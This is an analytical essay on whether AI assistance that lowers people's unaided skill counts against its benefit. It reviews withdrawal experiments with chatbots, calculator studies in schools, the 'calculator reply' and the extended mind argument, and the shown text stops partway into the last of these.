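# Whether Losing Unaided Skill Counts Against the Benefit of AI Assistance

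## What a lower score without AI measures, and when it would be a cost

An AI assistant can help a person do a task better today and leave that person less able to do it alone later. Researchers therefore distinguish *assisted performance*, which is how well a person does a task with the AI, from *unaided performance*, which is how well the same person does it without the AI. They usually run a *withdrawal test*, which gives some people AI help, removes it, and compares their unaided performance with that of people who never had it. Many of these tests appeared in 2025 and 2026, most of them with chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language). In several of them, the people who had used AI scored lower than those who had not.

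People disagree about how much a lower score without AI matters. Someone who will continue to have the assistant may have little use for a score that shows how well they work without it, just as few people with calculators miss doing long division by hand. Others reply that the assistant will sometimes be unavailable, that somebody has to be able to check its work, or that being able to do something oneself is valuable in its own right. To weigh these arguments, one first has to know what the low score measures, which is less obvious than the headlines suggest.

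### Three experiments with a vanishing assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on 1,222 American adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In the first experiment, 354 people were given fifteen fraction problems, ranging from one-step problems such as 5/6 − 1/3 to problems with three steps. For the first twelve, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, in a side panel. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The instructions had said that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. Participants could skip any problem, a wrong answer carried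 no penalty, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

Liu and colleagues then ran the fractions experiment again on 667 new people, with some fixes described below. They also ran a third experiment on 201 people, using reading questions like those on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The table gives the shares of the final, unaided problems that people solved and skipped.

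| Experiment | People analysed (AI / no AI) | Solved unaided (AI / no AI) | Skipped (AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 185 / 120 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 308 / 277 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 85 / 83 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

All three gaps in the solve rate run in the same direction and are statistically significant, but the largest is the least trustworthy. In the original fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Only people with GPT-5 could pass that bar by copying. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the no-AI group but 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the experiment compared a control group without its weakest members to an AI group that kept nearly all of its own.

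Liu and colleagues point out this problem themselves, and a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. If the AI group had lost the same share of people as the control group, it would have lost about 44 more. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the remaining 141 averaged about 0.75, level with the control group's 0.74. That assumption is extreme, since one of the three final problems was as simple as 3/4 ÷ 1/2, and a weak student may well solve it. Still, the gap is weak evidence on its own, because one assumption about exclusions could erase it.

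The repeat experiment is therefore the more reliable one. It opened with three easy problems that everyone did unaided, which Liu and colleagues used to decide whom to exclude. The two groups now lost people at nearly the same rate (11.7% with AI, 12.9% without), and the gap in solved problems shrank from seventeen points to six. Among only the people who had solved all three pretest problems, the gap was seven points (0.78 against 0.85). So there is a modest effect on fractions. But a gap in skipping as large as the one observed (0.10 against 0.07) would turn up by chance about one time in four even if AI made no difference, so the "reduced persistence" in the paper's title rests on the flawed first experiment and on the reading experiment, the smallest of the three.

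How people used the assistant seems to matter a good deal. In the repeat experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores on the pretest, but it consisted of only three easy sums. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, those who asked for hints may have differed from those who asked for answers in ways the pretest didn't measure.

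All of this happened within 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after the AI was removed. Liu and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether months of use would strengthen it or make it fade.

### A trial that came out the other way

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI access raised unaided scores. In supervised computer rooms, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College were each given a technical topic that most knew little about (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing). They had up to 35 minutes to read about it and write an essay. Students in half of the rooms were allowed to use generative AI, with a ChatGPT account open in the browser, and the rest were not. Everyone then took a short knowledge test without help. About a week later, they took a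 longer test and wrote a second essay, again without help.

Students in the AI rooms scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Each gap is 0.27 standard deviations, a unit that measures a difference relative to the spread of students' scores. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 among 747 trials of educational programmes.

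Students with AI also broke the rules of the first test more often, by 12.6 percentage points. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain at most about 2.2 of the 6.7 points. They also warn against reading the result as good news about AI in colleges generally. Their students had little else to do in the room and spent the same time learning with AI as without it, but a student at home may use the chatbot to finish early.

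Whether AI help lowers or raises later scores probably depends partly on whether the test covers the work the AI did. The adults in the fractions experiments could have the AI do the same operation they would soon be tested on. The undergraduates could have it draft an essay, but their test covered knowledge of the topic, and those with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. The chat logs also fit this explanation. Some students used ChatGPT to do the work for them, and their first essays were about half a standard deviation better than those of students without AI, but they had no advantage a week later, when they wrote alone. Students who had asked it to explain things tended to keep their advantage, although the subgroups were small and students chose how to use it.

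What the answer-seekers did is called *cognitive offloading*, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. A shopping list is a harmless example. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when offloading takes a little more deliberation. They reused the fractions task from Liu and colleagues and told participants beforehand that an unaided test was coming. Their assistant gave guidance by default and the full answer only on explicit request. People who had practised with this assistant later solved 62% of the test problems, against 65% for people who had practised alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 40% of those with the assistant ever asked for a complete answer, which Maier and colleagues suggest may be why their result differs from the earlier one.

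Maier and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed one of 0.20, which is what the better of the two fractions experiments by Liu and colleagues had found. It would therefore be a mistake to call their result a failed replication.

Another recent trial, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), also found no harm. Participants who had worked on a problem with AI answered follow-up questions about it without AI at least as well as the others, and people with less education did modestly better. The researchers call this "carry over" rather than learning because the questions came straight after the task and concerned the same problem. Contractor and Reyes set their estimates beside 22 others from thirteen randomized experiments and get an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That average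 mixes unrestricted chatbots with purpose-built tutors, and the losses often come from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviewed much of the same literature and concluded, it seems correctly, that effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and that no study yet supports a claim about the whole population in either direction.

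### Four things a low score can reflect

If a well-run withdrawal test finds a gap, the people who had AI may have lost a skill, or they may have failed to acquire one that the others acquired in the meantime. They may also have the skill but not bother to use it, or the sudden change may have disrupted their work. These explanations have very different consequences, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

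*Skill loss* is the decline of an ability that the person once had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, similarly defines deskilling as the wasting of a skill through sustained disuse while an AI does the work. A fifteen-minute session is too short to count as sustained disuse, and adults are unlikely to forget how to find a common denominator because a chatbot found it for them eleven times in a row.

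One result in the repeat experiment by Liu and colleagues looks like a loss of skill but may not be one. The people who had asked for answers scored eleven points lower on the final problems than on the pretest, while the control group's score did not change. However, the final problems were harder, since every pretest problem took a single step and two of the three final problems took more. The control group therefore probably improved, by refreshing a rusty school skill over eleven practice problems. The people who asked for answers may have missed that improvement without losing any skill they already had.

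*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a better candidate for real loss, a study of nineteen experienced endoscopists. After AI came into routine use, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. However, the study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

When a person has missed a gain rather than lost an ability, the right phrase is *skill not formed*. The clearest example comes from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), in which 124 people put six objects in order from a set of logical clues, first alone, then for twenty minutes with or without hints from a simulated AI, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each hint deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. Every group ended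 up faster and better than it had started. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 in the group with the larger deduction, and by 1.32 in the group with the smaller one. The statistical support for that ordering is thin (the comparison between the smaller deduction and no AI passes only a lenient one-sided test at the 10% level). Still, the pattern shows how a group can score below its controls once AI is withdrawn, even if nobody in it has lost any skill.

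Not every kind of help has this effect, even on the same sort of puzzle. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, Wu, Yao and colleagues found that hints that revealed three positions at once raised scores during use and did not lower later unaided scores on average (*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, 2026). Hints that revealed a single position did not raise scores during use, and the people who had them tended to do worse afterwards.

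Fan makes a related distinction between people whose ability in a field is largely formed and people whose ability is still forming, and adds that one person can be both at once, as when an experienced programmer takes up an unfamiliar library. Adults doing fractions on Prolific fall somewhere between the two. They learned fractions at school, and many will not have done them since. The practice problems were a chance to refresh the skill, which the group with GPT-5 could skip. The first problem of the final test, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also been one of the practice problems in both fractions experiments. Everyone had seen it a few minutes earlier, but people without AI who had solved it had done the work themselves, so a third of the test rewarded having done one particular sum. Maier and colleagues used new numbers throughout their test, so it is a purer measure of the general skill.

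A lower score can also reflect less effort. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the solve rate combines people's ability with their willingness to try. Leaving out skipped problems roughly separates the two. In the original fractions experiment, people who had used AI solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for controls. In the repeat, the figures were 79% and 83%. Leaving out skipped problems therefore narrows the gap from seventeen points to twelve in the original and from six to four in the repeat, a reduction of about a third in both cases. The separation is imperfect because people tend to skip problems they find hard. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability, because a wrong guess carried no penalty. But a participant who has no idea how to begin may also skip, since a wrong guess gains nothing.

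Incentives matter most if the lower score reflects reduced effort. Liu and colleagues paid people the same whatever they answered. Contractor and Reyes gave a lottery ticket for each correct response. Wu and colleagues paid a small bonus per puzzle in their logic-puzzle study with priced hints, where the cheap-hint group was as accurate as the others but slower, at 112 seconds a problem against 92. Perhaps people who have just lost a helper will still try hard when something depends on it. The trials can't settle that, because they differ in too many other ways and none varied only the pay. Liu and colleagues would also object to treating reduced effort as measurement error. They think that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more trouble than it did before. If that change lasted, people would have lost some willingness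 to work alone, which would be serious even if they had lost no knowledge.

Finally, a lower score may reflect disruption, since a person who has worked one way for ten minutes and must suddenly work another way will do badly for a while. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skill, notes that when a test immediately follows the removal of assistance, a drop may reflect motivation or adaptation to changed conditions. Liu and colleagues partly controlled for this in their second and third experiments by giving the control group a side panel too, with worked examples or reading tips, and removing it at the same moment. This made the change on the screen similar for both groups, but the task still changed more for the AI group, because losing three examples one has already read is a smaller change than losing a tool that solves the problem on request.

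Testing people after a delay would distinguish these readings better than argument can. Disruption should fade within a few problems, and a missed refresher course takes minutes to make up, whereas a skill lost over years should come back slowly, if at all. This is why the week's delay in the Middlebury trial matters so much, and why *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) holds that the results of Liu and colleagues, and others like them, do not by themselves establish durable skill loss. There is some evidence of a lasting deficit. In a trial by Barcaui (2025), included in Fan's review, 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. But the students were learning new material, so this too is a case of failing to form a skill rather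 than losing one.

### From a score to a cost

Whether a drop in skill counts against the benefit of AI help depends on what the person needed the skill for, which a test score doesn't measure. The relevant measure is *realized benefit*, how much better off the person is because of the help over the whole period that matters. *Immediate approval*, the user's rating or satisfaction at the moment of help, is easier to collect but can differ from realized benefit. At Middlebury the two agreed: 88% of those who used AI called it helpful, and the students in the AI rooms later estimated their own gain on the delayed test at 3.8 points, not far from the true 5.1. But in a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Maier and colleagues describe, high-school students who had practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in the exam and had not noticed anything wrong. That possibility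 is a problem for a *value learner*, an AI system that infers what a person values from behaviour and feedback and acts on the estimate, because what people do and say at the moment of help may give it very little information about how they will do in the exam.

A line of bookkeeping helps to keep track of where a missing skill could hurt. It comes from none of these papers and claims no more than a ledger does:

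benefit = p × V_with(S) + (1 − p) × V_without(S) + ω × S

Here S is the person's skill, and p is *availability*, the share of relevant occasions on which the person can use the assistant. On the remaining share, 1 − p, they must manage alone. V_with(S) is what the task is worth when a person of skill S does it with the AI, and V_without(S) is what it is worth when the same person does it alone. The *separate value of skill*, ω, is what a skill is worth to its holder apart from the output it produces in the task at hand. The realized benefit is the total minus the total that the same person would have had without the help.

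A withdrawal test measures only one term in that line, V_without. It sets availability to zero for a few minutes and records how well people perform. It cannot show how often the assistant will be unavailable in practice, or whether assisted performance will hold up once the skill has gone. The assisted scores in these experiments come from people whose skill has had no time to fade, and none of the experiments gave the assistant back afterwards. If effort or disruption explains part of the gap, the score also understates V_without on an ordinary day, because that part does not reflect a change in S.

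Losing skill can make a person worse off through each of the three terms. It lowers V_without because the person does worse when the assistant is missing than they would have done with the skill. It can also lower V_with. An AI's contribution can have a part that is the same whatever the user's skill (the *skill-neutral gain*, written α) and a part that grows with the user's skill (the *skill-dependent gain*, β). Someone who can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, or frame the question properly, may therefore get less out of the assistant even if it is always available. The loss can also matter through ω, because a person may value the ability for itself or need it to learn something else, as Liu and colleagues claim of fractions and algebra.

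S drops out of the same sum if the assistant is always available, assisted performance doesn't depend on the user's skill, and the skill has no separate value. A twenty-point deficit in a withdrawal test would then be real but wouldn't matter to the person. Those who say that losing a particular skill doesn't matter must hold that all three conditions are at least approximately true for that skill. Their opponents need only one condition to fail, but they still have to show by how much.

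### Compared with whom?

Suppose a task is worth 100 when a person does it alone and 130 when they do it with AI. After some years of relying on the AI, the person's skill has faded, and the task done alone is worth 80. Assume for now that the AI does the whole job, so the assisted value stays at 130, and set ω to zero.

A withdrawal test would find that this person scores 80 against 100, a deficit of 20. How much worse off that leaves them depends on whom we compare them with, and there are two natural choices. One is a person who never used AI and scores 100 every time. The other is a person who uses AI just as much but has kept the skill, scoring 130 with the assistant and 100 without it. The table shows the average value per task for each of them at three levels of AI availability.

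| Availability (p) | Never used AI | Uses AI, skill faded | Uses AI, skill kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 125 | 127 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 90 | 106 |

In the middle row, where the assistant is available nine times out of ten, the person whose skill has faded is 25 points better off than the one who never used AI and 2 points worse off than the one who kept in practice. The lost skill is therefore a cost, but far too small to outweigh the gain. Much of the argument over deskilling confuses these two claims, with one person defending the first against someone who has denied only the second, or the reverse. In the bottom row, where the assistant is mostly unavailable, the lost skill is a cost and also outweighs the gain: the person is 16 points worse off than if they had kept the skill, and 10 points worse off than if they had never used AI. AI use stops being a net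 benefit at some level of availability between those two rows.

The gap between the table's last two columns is twenty points multiplied by the share of occasions without the assistant, so no row shows the full twenty-point loss from the withdrawal test. This holds only because the table assumes that the assisted value stays at 130 when the skill declines. If the AI instead added 30 to whatever the person could do alone, the assisted value would fall to 110, and the person would lose the full twenty points on every occasion, however reliable the assistant. Giving the skill a separate value also adds to the loss. If S measures what the person can do alone, so that it falls from 100 to 80, and ω is 0.1, the loss grows by 2 points in every row, including the top one.

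The right comparison depends on the decision. A person deciding whether to use AI at all should look at someone who never used it. Withdrawal tests supply half of that comparison, because their control groups work without AI. A person who has already decided to use AI, or a company deciding how its assistant should behave, can learn more from looking at someone who uses AI and keeps the skill. Such people may exist. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, one group had the same assistant plus a short note after each problem, which described how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their practice. They solved 79% of the practice problems and 67% of the unaided ones, compared with 68% and 65% for people without AI. On these averages, the group got the help and kept the skill, but the evidence that the notes raised unaided scores is fairly weak, with a confidence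 interval that just includes no effect.

But keeping a skill usually takes practice, which uses up time that the assistant would otherwise have saved. The last column of the table leaves this time out, so it overstates the benefit of keeping the skill. At an availability of 0.9, anyone who spends more than 2 per task on practice would have done better to let the skill go.

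## The calculator reply: some skills are safe to give up

Most adults let their long division go once they had a calculator. People who think that lost skill is a minor matter often argue from this case to AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. The tool is nearly always at hand.
2. The tool is reliable.
3. The skill mattered only for the output it produced.
4. The effort that the tool saves goes to better uses.

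They conclude that a person who loses the skill gives up almost nothing and gains time for better things. The first three premises are meant to establish the three conditions under which losing the skill leaves a person no worse off: p is 1, V_with is the same at every level of skill (because nobody needs the old skill to catch the tool's mistakes), and ω is zero. The saved effort is an extra gain on other tasks, and someone who doubted that gain could still hold that losing the skill does no harm.

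### Whitehead, Carr and Plato

The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead famously stated the idea in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He attacked the maxim that people should make a habit of thinking about what they are doing. Civilization advances, he wrote, by increasing the number of important "operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He compared operations of thought to cavalry charges, which are few in number, need fresh horses and should come only at decisive moments.

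The philosopher John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), turns this passage into a defence of such assistants. He argues that mental labour is hard and finite, so time on trivial matters limits people's thinking about important ones. It would be good to shift some labour from the trivial to the important. AI assistants reduce the labour that trivial matters take, so it would be good to hand more of it to them.

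Danaher contrasts this with the view of Nicholas Carr, whose book *The Glass Cage* (2014) criticises automation. Carr argues that the conclusion follows only if people use the saved effort for more important thoughts and are still capable of having them. If relying on machines weakens the mind, people end up with more free time and less ability to use it. Carr's evidence is the generation effect, found in memory experiments in the 1970s, in which people recalled material better when they had to do more mental work to memorise it. This is a good reason to expect people to remember less of what they didn't work for, but it falls far short of showing that someone who leaves arithmetic to a machine becomes worse at thinking about everything else.

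Whitehead's remark also covers more than its modern use suggests. A person can perform an operation without thinking because a machine does it or because they have practised it until it is automatic. A mathematician who rearranges an equation by habit frees up attention and keeps the skill. So the remark supports memorising the multiplication table at least as well as it supports using a calculator.

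Defenders of new tools also often cite Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that writing will make people forgetful. They will rely on external marks instead of exercising their memory, and will seem wise without being so. The complaint looks silly to a modern reader because writing let people preserve ideas and build on them, and defenders usually conclude that today's worries about AI will look silly too. Danaher gives two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, writing and AI assistants both aid thought, but they may change people's mental work in different ways, so criticism of AI should be answered on its own merits. Second, Socrates looks wrong only with hindsight, which nobody yet has about AI assistants.

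### What happened to pupils with calculators

Calculators make a better test case than writing because researchers measured their effects. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, notes that a basic calculator cost nearly $50 in 1974 and that few classrooms had one. Within a few years the price had fallen sharply and almost every home had one. Opponents warned that pupils' test scores would fall, and researchers ran more than 120 studies of how calculators affected students.

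Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover much of this work. Hembree combined 79 studies from 1969 to 1982 in his doctoral dissertation and published the results with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. Ellington, another of Dessart's students, used Hembree's method on 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. The studies compared pupils who learned with calculators to those who learned without them, and both researchers separated tests that allowed calculators from those that did not. A test without calculators is in effect a withdrawal test for the pupils who had learned with them.

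Ellington found that when the test allowed calculators, pupils who had learned with them did significantly better in basic mathematical operations and problem solving, at every grade and ability level. When the test did not allow calculators, learning with one still improved problem solving in every grade. It also improved the paper-and-pencil skills of weaker pupils in all grades and of average pupils in high school. It neither helped nor hindered the paper-and-pencil skills of average pupils up to grade 8 (about age 14) or of strong pupils in any grade.

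Hembree found that calculator use had no significant effect on pupils' grasp of concepts in any grade. The results for paper-and-pencil skills were also generally reassuring, but he and Dessart reported one exception. In grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten, sustained calculator use appeared to hold back the basic skills of average pupils. A later review of international research, reported in the education magazine Tes, similarly concluded that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic. It recommended frequent, unrestricted access in secondary school but not daily use in primary school.

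This research has weaknesses. Marilyn Suydam, who reviewed 24 of the earliest studies in 1976, thought most were poorly designed, and many had small samples and short periods of calculator use. Hembree had little data on children below grade 3, and Ellington had too little data on whether pupils retained their skills to reach a significant result. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, cite more recent studies that link heavier calculator use with weaker mathematical skill, although people who are weak at mathematics may simply use calculators more.

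Even if all these results are sound, a bigger problem with using them to defend the calculator reply is that hardly any of the pupils lost the skill. In the main comparisons, pupils had calculators as part of traditional mathematics teaching, and most kept their paper-and-pencil skills or formed them as well as other pupils did. The studies therefore show that a tool and a skill can coexist when a teacher sees to it, but they can't show that people who lose the skill get on well without it. The evidence for that claim is the common experience of adults who have forgotten long division, which is fairly persuasive but is not a trial.

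The classroom research gives some support to the premise about freed effort. Ellington reports that Suydam found in 1981 that pupils with calculators tried a wider variety of methods and were more willing to take on difficult problems, though their problem-solving scores did not differ significantly. Liu and colleagues fear that AI has the opposite effect and reduces persistence. But the comparison is limited because Suydam's pupils still had their calculators, while the adults in the fractions experiments had just lost their chatbot.

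### A calculator that gave wrong answers

LaCour and colleagues tested whether undergraduates would become suspicious when a calculator gave wrong answers. They told the students they were helping to pilot a tutoring program, and programmed an on-screen calculator to get certain problems wrong. They counted a student as suspicious on a problem if the student typed it in again or ignored the display and entered the correct answer.

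In the first study, 120 students had a rigged calculator that added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. In the second, another 120 students had one that added 120% to the same two answers and gave impossible answers to two new problems. The table shows, for each problem, how many of the students who used the calculator became suspicious.

| Study | Problem | Correct answer | Answer displayed | Suspicious users |
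|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 1 | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 2 | 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 2 | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| 2 | −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

Half of the students saw the first two problems in a real-life setting, with the subtraction posed as a question about their grandmother's age. In the second study this made them more likely to notice the errors, presumably because the calculator's answer, 114, was an implausible age in 1994 for a woman born in 1942. When LaCour and colleagues asked for feedback at the end, only 4 of the 120 students with the rigged calculator in the first study said they had suspected it, compared with 47 of the 120 in the second.

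In a third study, 122 students had the chance to get a $5 gift card for doing well. They scored higher on the general mathematics questions than the earlier students but were no more suspicious of the calculator. In all three studies, students with better numeracy scores were more likely to notice the errors, though no less likely to use the calculator.

The experiment shows how heavily the case for giving up arithmetic depends on the calculator being reliable. When the calculator worked properly, 97.5% of the students got the subtraction right. Most of them were not checking its answers, but with an ordinary calculator they would have done well anyway, because it would have made almost no errors. The experiment does not establish that calculators have made students gullible, since trusting a calculator is normally sensible and there was no comparison group of people who had grown up without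 calculators.

Even with a perfect calculator, the user still has to decide what to calculate. LaCour and colleagues also asked students for the value of −5.25², and the calculator was not rigged for this problem. The answer is negative because 5.25 is squared before the minus sign is applied, but only 7 of the 120 students in the second study got it right. Most of the others squared 5.25 correctly and then dropped the minus sign.

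The same difficulty arises when nurses work out doses. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a literature review, describes three studies of calculators in dosage examinations. In one, students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. Another found that calculators slightly improved overall performance but did not help with conceptual problems, and the third found no significant difference. So even with a calculator, performance depends on the skill of knowing which sum to do. The calculator reply holds if it covers only the ability to do the sum by hand.

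### The abacus and the calculator

David Krakauer, a researcher on complex systems, divides tools for thinking into complementary ones, such as the abacus, and competitive ones, such as the calculator. Danaher tries to define the two terms precisely in a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank. A complementary tool improves people's performance, and once they have mastered it, they can do the task about as well with a mental version of it. Expert abacus users, for example, can picture the beads and calculate without them. A competitive tool improves performance only while people have it. Without it, they are no better at the task than before, and possibly worse. Someone who multiplies 1,237 by 456 on a calculator sees the answer but not the method.

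Krakauer thinks AI is rapidly adding to the stock of competitive tools, and he worries about how this will affect people's abilities and freedom. Danaher finds the distinction useful but too simple, because tools probably lie on a spectrum. For example, he thinks much better with a notepad and pen, and no mental copy could replace them, but they don't do his thinking for him.

A tool's place on the spectrum also seems to depend on how people use it. The calculator is Krakauer's example of a competitive tool, yet weaker pupils calculated better on paper after learning with one. The chatbot in the fractions experiments seems to have done less harm to people who asked for hints than to those who asked for answers.

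The novelist R. Scott Bakker makes a more basic criticism, which Danaher quotes in the IEET essay. Writing, too, falls on the competitive side of Krakauer's line, and few people regret it. Bakker argues that every tool involves trade-offs, and that since Krakauer can't know how AI will change the way people think, he can't reliably use the distinction to judge whether the change will be good.

Bakker seems right about this. Calling a tool competitive roughly means predicting that its users would gain nothing, or lose something, on a withdrawal test. That leaves open whether they will ever have to do without it. But his point doesn't favour AI either. Danaher replies that AI may not turn out well even if past tools did, and that uncertainty about its effects is a poor reason to embrace it. The sensible course is to check whether the four premises hold for each task.

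### How far an AI assistant resembles a calculator

A calculator carries out a few operations and leaves the user to choose among them and interpret the result. Liu and colleagues describe current AI as a new kind of cognitive support because it "solves anything", rarely refuses and answers instantly. A pupil who no longer has to do long division can spend the time setting up the problem, but a chatbot will set up the problem too. This makes it harder to assume that people will put the effort they save to better use. In the IEET essay, Danaher considers the extreme case, in which machines are better than people at every mental task and there may be no rewarding work left to move on to.

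In less extreme cases, people can still choose what to do with the time they save, as the Middlebury undergraduates did when they used some of it to read. It also matters little how many other things an AI can do when someone is handing over a single task. A cook who uses a chatbot only to convert cups to grams is using it as a calculator.

An AI assistant's reliability varies much more than a calculator's. Apart from rounding, a calculator gives the right answer to any sum the user enters. A language model is right almost every time on some kinds of question and less often on others, and its wrong answers can read just like its right ones. It is now nearly as reliable as a calculator for school arithmetic, but still much less reliable for summarizing a long contract, and someone who hasn't read the contract may not know that the summary leaves out a clause.

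People's failure to notice a tool's mistakes hardly matters if it makes one mistake in a million uses, but it matters a good deal if it makes one in fifty. The rigged calculator gives little reason to expect that people would notice those mistakes. We can't learn from the fractions experiments how people would cope with a less reliable tool, because GPT-5 had the solutions and so was about as dependable as a calculator.

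People also have less control over an AI assistant than over a calculator. A pocket calculator belongs to its user, costs little, needs no connection, and works the same way for years. Most people reach an AI assistant through a company that runs it on its own computers, and the company can raise the price, withdraw a model or change what the model will do. Someone who has given up a skill then relies on that company's future decisions as well as on the technology. If several companies offer similar assistants, losing one is only an inconvenience, and people can run some models on their own machines, but a worker whose employer permits only one assistant is in a weaker position.

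The last difference is in what a skill leads to. Liu and colleagues concede that fraction arithmetic and reading comprehension may seem suitable for delegation, but they argue that people cannot reach algebra or critical reasoning without first mastering these skills conceptually. If so, the skills matter for more than the answers they produce. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which trouble with fractions predicted later trouble with mathematics.

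Liu and colleagues' own experiments don't test this claim, since none of the participants went on to learn algebra. The earlier research doesn't establish it either, because a child may find fractions and algebra hard for the same reason. The calculator studies suggest that pupils can hand over some of the calculation and still learn what comes next. Hembree found no harm to their grasp of concepts, and Ellington found that their problem solving improved. But those pupils were also getting ordinary mathematics lessons. The two warnings in the calculator research, about grade 4 and about daily use in primary school, concern children who are still forming basic skills, which fits what Liu and colleagues say.

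The prerequisite objection has a limit. Suppose a person needs fractions only to learn algebra, and an AI assistant can do the algebra as well. Losing fractions then harms them only if the algebra eventually leads to something they must do unaided, must be able to judge, or value for itself. For an adult who has finished with school mathematics, it may well not. Nobody knows yet whether it will for a ten-year-old, and a child who never learns fractions may have ruled out engineering before she could consider whether she wanted to do it.

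### Where the reply succeeds

The calculator reply succeeds for many tasks. These tasks are narrow, and a person can specify them exactly without knowing how to do them by hand. The tool rarely gets them wrong, or its mistakes are obvious or do little harm. If the tool disappears, another is easy to find or the work can wait. The reply also requires that the person already understands whatever the skill was meant to lead to, or has no use for it, and doesn't much care about doing the job themselves.

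For most adults, long division and square roots by hand meet these conditions. So do some tasks people now give to AI, such as formatting references in a journal's house style. But the same task can be safe for one person to give up and not for another. An accountant can stop adding up columns by hand and lose nothing she needs, but her seven-year-old son should keep doing the same sums for now because he is using them to learn how numbers work.

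## The extended mind reply: the person and the tool as one thinker

Defenders of the calculator admit that people lose a skill but argue that they can do without it. A more ambitious reply is that people haven't lost the skill at all. If someone thinks with an AI assistant all day, the assistant may have become part of their mind, just as their memory is. On this view, the skill has moved to the assistant rather than disappeared, and testing the person without the assistant means testing them without part of their mind.

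In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the idea with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, so the only reason to treat it differently is that it lies outside the head, and whether that matters is the point in dispute.

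The general rule behind this is the parity principle. Clark and Chalmers claim that a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does something we would readily accept as part of that thinking had it happened in the head.

Their second example extends the claim from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was already in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

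A notebook forgotten in a drawer is not part of anyone's mind, so Clark and Chalmers list four features that set Otto's notebook apart. He rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it (constant use). He can get at the information without difficulty (easy access). He accepts what he reads there without question (automatic trust). And the information is there because he consciously accepted it earlier (past endorsement). They are less sure that past endorsement is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of these tests, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, good at using them, and trusting, but many more people fit that description now.

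### What removing the assistant explains

Clark and Chalmers write that when a person loses a tool they think with, the competence of the whole system drops "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". Nobody would test Inga's memory by damaging it first. By the same reasoning, if someone works with AI all day, their unaided score is the score of a damaged thinker and is little evidence of how well they normally think.

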